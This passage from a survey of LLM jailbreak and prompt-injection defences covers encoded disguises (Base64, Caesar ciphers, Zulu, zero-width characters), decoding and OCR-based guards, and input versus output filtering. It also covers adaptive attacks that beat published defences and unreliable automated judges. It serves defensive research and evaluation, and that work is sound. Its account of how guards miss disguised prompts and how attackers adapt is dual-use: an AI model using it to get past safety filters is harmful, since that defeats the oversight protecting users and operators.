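Detecting an encoding gives little evidence of what the user wants. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, pairs a risky example of each disguise with a harmless one. Someone may want to decode a Base64 string that contains "Hello World", learn why web addresses write a space as "%20", practise pronouncing pinyin (Chinese in Latin letters), or track order A7B3D. A filter that blocked every unusual string would wrongly block all these requests. To avoid this, it has to interpret what the string means.

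Many filters miss disguised text that the model behind them can still understand, and published tests have found examples. A filter should therefore check the text in every form the model can understand, or else check what the model does with it. An unchanged filter can become inadequate when the model is replaced, if the new model can read encodings that the old one couldn't.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 19 kinds of encoding, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts when they were written in any true cipher. When the harmful prompts used full-width letters, Llama Guard blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none, though NFKC normalisation would have turned those letters into ordinary ones.

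A high block rate doesn't prove that a guard has read the text. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful prompts when their letters had extra accents and similar marks, but it blocked 45 of 100 harmless prompts in plain text.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to find out why the guards miss disguised harmful prompts. A guard may fail to recover the meaning, and so need a decoder, or it may recover the meaning and still answer "safe", in which case more training could help. They trained a small classifier to recognise harmful plain prompts from a guard's internal activations, then applied it unchanged to the disguised ones. At first it seemed to work on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. After controls for prompt length, prompts the classifier had already seen and other factors, only 3 encodings remained for Llama Guard and 4 for WildGuard.

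The clearest surviving case is text with invisible zero-width characters. For about 8 in 100 prompts on Llama Guard and 7 in 100 on WildGuard, the harmful content was detectable in the guard's activations, but the guard still passed the prompt. For ciphers, the method can't distinguish the two kinds of failure. It also can't prove that a guard could have used the content in its decision, which would require changing the activations and checking whether the verdict changes.

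### Decoding before classification

If a guard can't read a cipher, the obvious remedy is to decode it first. *DecipherGuard* (2025) adds a layer that does this for three disguises:

1. Try to decode the prompt as Base64.
2. Detect the language, and if it is Zulu, translate it into English with Google's service.
3. Try all 25 possible shifts of a Caesar cipher, and keep whichever of the 26 versions (including the original) looks most like English.

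The guard then classifies the result. Zhang and colleagues say that DecipherGuard repairs much of the weakness it set out to fix.

The layer covers only a fixed list of encodings, and it would need extra rounds of decoding if one encoding were applied on top of another. Decoding can also corrupt normal text. The word "rain", for example, is valid Base64. It decodes to three bytes that aren't valid UTF-8, so a decoder that accepts only readable text will leave it unchanged, but one without that check would replace it with junk. It is safest for the guard to check both the original and the decoded version.

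The basic decoding steps need little computation. Translation adds a delay and sends the user's words to another company. It also means that the guard classifies Zulu speakers' prompts by their machine translations.

When an AI agent runs commands on a computer, a system can ask the user to approve suspicious commands instead of automatically allowing or blocking them. *ClawGuard* (2026) looks for signs of disguise in a command, such as text that the computer would decode and immediately run. It simplifies the command so that its other rules can check it, and holds commands with a medium or high disguise score until the user approves them. Asking the user makes false alarms less disruptive. However, a user who gets many requests may start approving them without reading, and may be no better than the filter at working out what a disguised command does.

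### Rendering the text and reading it back

Rendering doesn't need the list of tricks that a decoder or homoglyph table needs, because it starts from what a person would see on the screen. A program draws the text as an image, and optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image back into text. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) proposed this defence for language systems in general, before chat assistants were common.

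In one of their examples, a sentence appears on the screen as "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321 and an invisible control character reverses them. A translation system gave the account number as 4321. In another example, invisible control characters cut the toxicity score of an insult from 96.8 to 8.2 per cent. OCR should recover the visible sentence in both cases, and it would also handle look-alike letters that nobody had put in a table.

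If only the filter uses the OCR text, though, it checks account 1234 while the model receives 4321. If the model also uses the OCR text, the system loses everything that isn't visible, including the Cyrillic letter that is breaking someone's program. An extra model must also read an image of each prompt, and any mistake it makes becomes part of the text.

An attacker can cause such mistakes deliberately. In *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023), the researchers added up to five small accents and similar marks to a sentence, chosen to mislead the system. When OCR read the text first, IBM's toxicity classifier was right 87.6 per cent of the time on clean text and 31.8 per cent on marked text. Two marks were enough to lower its accuracy below 50 per cent. People had little trouble in a survey with 200 participants, where between 80 and 99.5 per cent judged each of 12 sample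 sentences correctly.

Removing the OCR step didn't solve the problem. A translation model that works directly from images of text fell from 57.9 to 24.5 on a standard quality score. Stripping the marks from the filter's copy before rendering should help against this trick, but it could damage text in languages that need accents.

More recent work gives the image to a language model, mostly to prevent prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions that the model treats as its user's. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests Pictionary, a system that turns untrusted text into black letters on a white page. The user's own instructions stay as text, which may help the model distinguish them from the untrusted text.

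*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) found that this protection depends on the injected command. Across six models, converting text to images made commands to add text or change the format work less often. But Qwen remained vulnerable to commands that replaced its answer, and on some models attackers regained much of their lost success by trying a few alternatives. The study recommends testing each kind of command separately and checking whether the model can still answer questions that combine evidence from several places.

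These results don't carry over directly to disguised jailbreaks. An injected command in an image is still legible, and the defender hopes the model will treat it as content. With a disguised word, the defender instead wants the system to read the word and recognise its meaning.

Letter-shape drawings are also hard for OCR, which would probably transcribe a drawing of "TEA" as rows of # signs, since those are the characters on the page. A model that takes in the whole picture has a better chance, and the models in the earlier comparisons usually read drawings better as images than as text. However, even the best model made too many mistakes for a filter to rely on.

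### Reasoning first

A guard can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Reasoning helped Qwen 3 4B refuse prompts with broken words, and it may also help a guard if the guard spells out the disguised word.

GuardReasoner, one of the guards that Wang and colleagues tested, works like this. Their comparison includes no character-level disguises, but its 315 harmful prompts in Bengali are a reasonable test of whether a guard can read text unlike most of its training data. When used to check prompts, GuardReasoner let through 35 per cent of them, compared with 80 per cent for WildGuard and 95 per cent for Llama Guard. The three guards also differ in their training, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference.

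GuardReasoner was also among the slowest guards and used the most memory. Most of the others added half a second of delay or less. When GuardReasoner checked only the prompt, it had one of the higher false-alarm rates on harmless requests that look harmful. Reasoning can't help if the guard misreads the disguise, and a long chain of reasoning gives the attacker more text to influence.

### Checking the answer

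Filtering the model's output avoids much of the difficulty of reading disguised prompts. A user who disguises a word in a question usually still wants a readable answer, and the filter can judge that answer without knowing what the disguised word was.

Wang and colleagues tested three guards both as prompt checks and as output checks. Their "pass rates", which make output checks look far better, count different things for the two uses. The rate for a prompt check includes every hostile prompt that the guard allowed, even if the model then refused it, while the rate for an output check includes only the harmful answers that got through. Attack success rates can be compared between the two uses. The table gives the average rate over eight of the nine attacks, leaving out a multi-turn attack that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with any of these guards in place. Without a guard,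 the average is 15.2 per cent.

| Guard | Checks the prompt | Checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| WildGuard | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| GuardReasoner | 3.7% | 4.0% |

Overall, output checks did not stop more attacks. Checking the answer did help all three guards slightly against the two kinds of attack that hide the prompt's meaning, one in Bengali and one that splits the request into harmless-looking parts. The largest gain was GuardReasoner's on the split requests, where successful attacks fell from 8 in 100 to 3, but that difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

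The clearer advantage is fewer false alarms. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10 per cent of harmless requests that look harmful when given only the prompt, and less than 5 per cent when also given the answer. A question about poison might come from a novelist or a worried parent, and the answer often shows that nothing dangerous has happened.

The main cost is delay, since a guard that checks the finished answer has to wait for it. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, describe three designs:

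- **Full detection** checks the complete answer before the user gets any of it.
- **Partial detection** checks the text as the model produces it and can stop early. This is faster for the user, but the filter has to judge an unfinished answer, and some harmful text may already be on the screen.
- **Regeneration** discards a bad answer and asks the model to try again, up to a fixed number of times.

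Regenerating an answer the filter has flagged is riskier than returning a refusal, because each new attempt gives the filter another chance to miss a harmful answer. Suppose a disguised prompt gets a harmful answer 80 per cent of the time and the filter misses one harmful answer in ten. With one attempt, a harmful answer reaches the user 8 per cent of the time. With up to five independent attempts, this rises to about 23 per cent.

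Output checks also fail if the answer is disguised. A user can ask for a reply in Base64, and a model that can write Base64 may provide it. The answer then needs the same decoding and restoration steps as the prompt before the filter checks it.

### Combining input and output checks

Outsiders know little about how the big commercial assistants arrange these checks because, as Dhahbi and Thimmaraju note, the details are proprietary. Earlier researchers inferred from response times that ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat used keyword filters and monitored answers as the model wrote them, but this evidence is indirect and concerns products from several years ago.

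Dhahbi and Thimmaraju tried to find the weak points of newer systems from the outside. They sent 3,312 test prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 13 techniques that each targeted one supposed layer of defence. On a scale that gives partial credit for partly harmful answers, techniques aimed at literal checks of the prompt scored 13 per cent, while those aimed at output checks scored 72 to 79 per cent.

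The low figure is encouraging because altered characters are a common way to evade a literal check. But the team couldn't observe which layer stopped a prompt, or whether a given layer existed. Many of the refusals may have come from the model's own training. A high score for "output" techniques might mean that those prompts were better at persuading the model, not that an output filter checked the answers and missed them.

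The evidence for using both checks is stronger where researchers control the whole system. Zhang and colleagues cite Xin and colleagues (2026), who found that at least one filter, on the input or the output, caught nearly every jailbreak they tested. Zhang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Fairoze and colleagues (2026) that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate hostile prompts from harmless ones in every case. A small input filter will therefore always miss some prompts that only the model can decipher, and the output check is the next chance to catch them.

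False alarms also add up. If an input check and an output check each wrongly stop 1 per cent of ordinary exchanges, independently of each other, about 20,000 exchanges in a million end in a needless refusal. A defender can reduce this by using the fast detectors only to select prompts for the slow checks, not to block them. If the detector measures characters per token, roughly 9,000 prompts in the million would need to be decoded and reasoned about. The output check should still cover every answer, because a wide drawing or a single altered letter may not trigger the detector.

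## Testing whether a defence holds

SmoothLLM and the perplexity filter both did well in early tests and much worse in later ones that used other attacks. A defender can catch many such failures before deployment by testing in this order:

1. **State the attacker's knowledge and budget.** Write down which parts of the defence the attacker knows, how many prompts they can send and how much computation they can use. This exposes a defence that looks strong only because the test attacker was weak.
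2. **Measure the undefended model**, with the same prompts, settings and judge. This shows how many of the refusals would have happened without the defence.
3. **Run the transformation on plain harmful requests, with no attack.** This reveals a transformation that itself weakens refusals, as retokenisation did on Vicuna.
4. **Run known attacks.** This catches a defence that fails at its stated job, or code that doesn't do what its description claims.
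5. **Run disguises that the designer has not seen.** Somebody else should choose them after the designer has frozen the code. This exposes rules that only cover a list, like those of Khan and P's fixed sanitiser.
6. **Run an adaptive attack**, designed with knowledge of the defence. This reveals a defence that works only while attackers ignore it.
7. **Measure ordinary use, in several languages and in code.** This reveals a defence that gets its low success rate by blocking or garbling honest prompts.

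A small version of step 7 can also go first. Before running any attacks, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) drops defences that damage ordinary answers too much, which avoids testing defences that nobody would deploy. The full version should still come last, because a designer may tighten a rule after step 6, and each change can cause new damage.

To assess how a guard affects ordinary use, Wang and colleagues measure delay, memory use and the share of harmless prompts it blocks. These measures are enough for a filter that passes prompts on unchanged, but for a transformation the tester also has to check that the answers are still right, for example by running the model's code and by asking speakers of each language to compare answers with and without the defence.

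### The Purple Problem

When a defended model gives an answer that a judge calls harmful, the defence may have failed to enforce its rule, or its rule may differ from the judge's idea of harm. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removes the second possibility by replacing the judgement of harm with a rule that a program can check exactly. An answer is unsafe if it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital, and safe otherwise.

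They used GPT-3.5 to write 3,552 questions containing the word, on 17 topics, and kept 285 for testing. Three models with about seven billion parameters avoided the word in only 11 to 15 per cent of their answers. After fine-tuning, all three avoided it every time. Kim and colleagues then added one of three input defences:

- GPT-3.5 paraphrases the prompt.
- Four example exchanges, in which the model declines a question about purple, go in front of the prompt.
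- A filter rejects prompts with unusual perplexity or length.

The attacker knew everything about the system, including the fine-tuned model's parameters. The table shows how often the answers avoided the word. The last column gives the rate when the attacker had adapted to the defence.

| Model | Defence | Plain questions | Standard suffix | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Paraphrase | 100% | 100% | 10.2% |
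| Llama | Examples | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama | Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | Paraphrase | 100% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Vicuna | Examples | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Vicuna | Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2 | Paraphrase | 100% | 99.6% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 | Examples | 100% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 24.2% |

Seven of the nine combinations stopped nearly all attacks that used the standard suffix, but none of them stopped even 40 per cent of the adapted attacks. Paraphrasing held up best on average. On two models, the examples failed even against the unadapted attack, which testing only on Vicuna would not have revealed.

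Kim and colleagues conclude that no filter based on perplexity or length could have separated their adapted prompts from ordinary ones. Their figures support this only for perplexity averaged over the whole prompt. A windowed filter might still have caught some of the adapted prompts.

An exact rule may also be a poor measure of harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that unsafe answers could be defined as those containing the word "hibiscus". That definition would be precise but have nothing to do with safety. The Purple Problem tests whether a defence can enforce a rule under hard conditions, since "purple" is often the natural answer to a question about purple. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a real safety rule would fail. The gap between the last two columns is more useful because it shows that a good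 score against a fixed attack can mean little.

The exact rule makes output checks look perfect, because a program can find every answer that contains "purple". Kim and colleagues also got a perfect result on a public toxicity benchmark, by filtering answers with the tool that the benchmark uses to score them. Measured toxicity fell from between 32 and 92 per cent to zero on all five models. This gave no evidence that the tool recognises toxicity well, so a tester should never use the same classifier as both the defence and the judge.

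### Adaptive attacks since 2023

In 2023, Jain and colleagues had some reason to expect defences to hold up better for text than for images. Attacks on text needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, and the optimiser could not make a suffix both probable and effective. They concluded that standard adaptive attacks were hard because text optimisers were weak, but warned that this might change quickly.

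They had already found an exception. With full access to a paraphrasing model, they made it return all ten tokens of an adversarial string unchanged, though they expected this to be much harder without access to the model's parameters. The following year, Kim and colleagues got past GPT-3.5 as a paraphraser without such access and without needing a stronger optimiser.

The result of a test also depends on how many steps the optimiser is allowed. On the Llama model, it needed 100 steps to find a working suffix before fine-tuning and more than 500 afterwards. Kim and colleagues then trained the model on examples of such suffixes, and it resisted new ones of the same kind every time. With 2,300 steps, the optimiser found a suffix that worked on 91 per cent of the questions. This defence would probably have passed a test that stopped at 500 steps, as Jain and colleagues' did. *An Interpretable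 N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) weakens the 2023 belief further. It adapted several known attacks to stay under a limit on perplexity, and the adapted prompts were closer to ordinary text than the originals because their word pairs were more common.

The broadest adaptive evaluation so far is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two of the 12 are meant to stop jailbreaks: RPO, which adds a protective prompt, and Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist. Attacks succeeded 96 to 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100 per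 cent against Circuit Breakers, using a different kind of attack.

The other ten defences target prompt injection. The table shows some of the results. "Fixed" means a standard attack prompt, and "adaptive" means an automated search with up to 800 queries. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Gemini tasks completed |
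|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so it couldn't show whether any defence helped. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks completed.

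On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75 to 47 per cent over 80 scenarios, a larger drop than chance in the choice of scenarios would explain. This conflicts with Nasr and colleagues' claim that defences like Spotlighting make a model no more robust. However, they note that the search varies a lot between runs, and they expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini as well.

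As a group, people did better than the search, though this compares many people's attempts with a single search. In a contest with over 500 participants, at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios used for both methods, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the search beat the other two.

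None of the 12 defences retokenises the prompt, restores characters or votes over altered copies, so the evidence about those methods is indirect. It is still a strong reason to distrust results from fixed attacks. Even if an adaptive attack fails, a different attacker or a larger budget might still break the defence.

### How the judge changes the result

Someone or something has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and common methods can disagree about the same answer. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about tea, and a tester asks how long to steep it. These are three possible replies:

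| Reply | Refusal-phrase check | Score for useful content | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with tea." | attack failed | zero | refusal |
| "A team has long steps in milk." | attack succeeded | zero | confused |
| "Sorry for the delay. Four minutes." | attack failed | high | full answer |

A transformation that garbles prompts will produce many replies like the second. The phrase check makes the defence look useless and the content score makes it look excellent, but neither shows that the model would probably have confused an honest user too. A tester should therefore count refusals, confused replies and harmful answers separately.

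Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels on two sets of English answers. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer covers each, did best. On the first set, it agreed with people 92.3 per cent of the time and wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5 per cent agreement. If a defence stopped every attack, JADES could still count about 6 per cent of them as successes at that error rate.

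The second set has 330 answers, excluding outright refusals, and people labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels 85.5 per cent of the time, but labelling every answer "failed" would score 77.9 per cent. The judge's other scores imply that it found 55 of the 73 successes, missed 18 and wrongly counted 30 failures as successes. Its overall success rate would be 25.8 per cent, close to the human figure of 22.1 only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. A defence that changes the style of the answers could change how much they cancel.

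*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) seems to contradict Mu's results. It compared four judges with human labels on answers from four open models and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. HarmBench's classifier, which was in both studies, agreed with people 88.3 per cent of the time on Mu's first set. The choice of answers probably explains much of the gap. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for answers that StrongREJECT had already scored as harmful, then used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. This selection removed the obvious refusals that any judge gets right.

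Its result therefore doesn't describe an ordinary test set, but it does matter for the answers that a study counts as successes. By the paper's own counts, people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers harmful, about 22 per cent. (The paper apparently prints the percentages for harmful and harmless answers the wrong way round, and elsewhere gives the total as 6,442.)

Human labels also depend on the instructions given to the labellers. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model was trying to comply, even if its answer wouldn't work. StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing an answer is. A confident but useless answer could count as harmful under one rule and harmless under the other, so researchers should publish their labelling rules.

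An attacker can also target the judge. Maloyan fooled a small judge model in up to 73.8 per cent of attempts, and a committee of seven different models reduced this to 19.3 per cent. An adaptive attack that uses a judge's scores as feedback may learn to fool the judge even if nobody intends it. The tester should use one judge to guide the attack and another to count successes, then have people read the answers counted as harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason.

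### Equal averages

Suppose two defences have these attack success rates on four models:

| Model | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Second | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Third | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| Fourth | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 15% | 15% |

Defences A and B both halve the average rate. A halves it on every model, while B triples it on the fourth. B is the better choice for someone who runs the first model, but a company that runs the fourth would be safer with no defence than with B. Retokenisation had a similarly uneven effect on drawn words, with an average change of zero but a large rise on GPT-4.

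To show that a defence makes a model worse, the tester has to run the same prompts with and without it. In the contest, participants wrote different prompts for each challenge. With PromptGuard in place, the share of successful submissions rose from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 1.5 to 8.9 per cent on Grok 4. But a filter that only blocks suspicious text can hardly make a model more likely to follow the text it lets through. The contest also paid $200 for the shortest prompt that worked, so anyone who succeeded had a reason to keep submitting near-copies, which would raise the rate.

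### 50 prompts or 500

For a measured rate p on n prompts, the Wilson interval gives a 95 per cent range for the true rate, with z = 1.96:

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Unlike the simpler margin based on p(1 − p)/n alone, it still gives a sensible range when no attack succeeds.

| Measured rate | 50 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 to 7.1% | 0 to 0.8% |
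| 10% | 4.3 to 21.4% | 7.7 to 12.9% |
| 50% | 36.6 to 63.4% | 45.6 to 54.4% |

Finding no successes in 50 attempts is therefore compatible with a true success rate of 7 per cent. For defence B on the fourth model, the increase was 20 percentage points. Using the simpler margin, the range around that increase is 5 to 35 points with 50 prompts in each condition, and 15 to 25 points with 500.

These ranges account only for chance differences in which prompts were sampled. Chouldechova and colleagues are more concerned about systematic errors, which a larger sample doesn't reduce. If the judge miscounts confused replies, using 500 prompts gives a narrower range around the wrong number.

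### Repeated attempts

Most tables report the success of a single attempt, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At p = 0.1, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 65 per cent. As with voting over altered copies, an average rate isn't enough for this calculation, because individual prompts can differ widely.

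Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts many times at different settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Average success on one attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success rates of individual prompts became much more varied. A tester therefore needs to run each prompt several times and report success after one, ten and perhaps a hundred attempts, especially when the defence uses random changes.

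It is a mistake to compare one method's single attempts with the best of another's many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Over 10,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost certainly record a false success. The study recommends collecting several answers that the judge calls harmful for each request, and multiplying the measured success rate by the share of those answers that people confirm. If a judge reports 80 per cent success and people confirm a quarter of the answers it flagged, the corrected rate is 20 per cent. The correction does not account for harmful answers that the judge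 missed.

Some defences make an attacker need more attempts. In the prompt-injection tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard, counting only the scenarios where the search succeeded. A program can easily send that many queries. The increase matters more if the service limits each account to a few suspicious prompts, although an attacker may have several accounts or practise on an open model first.
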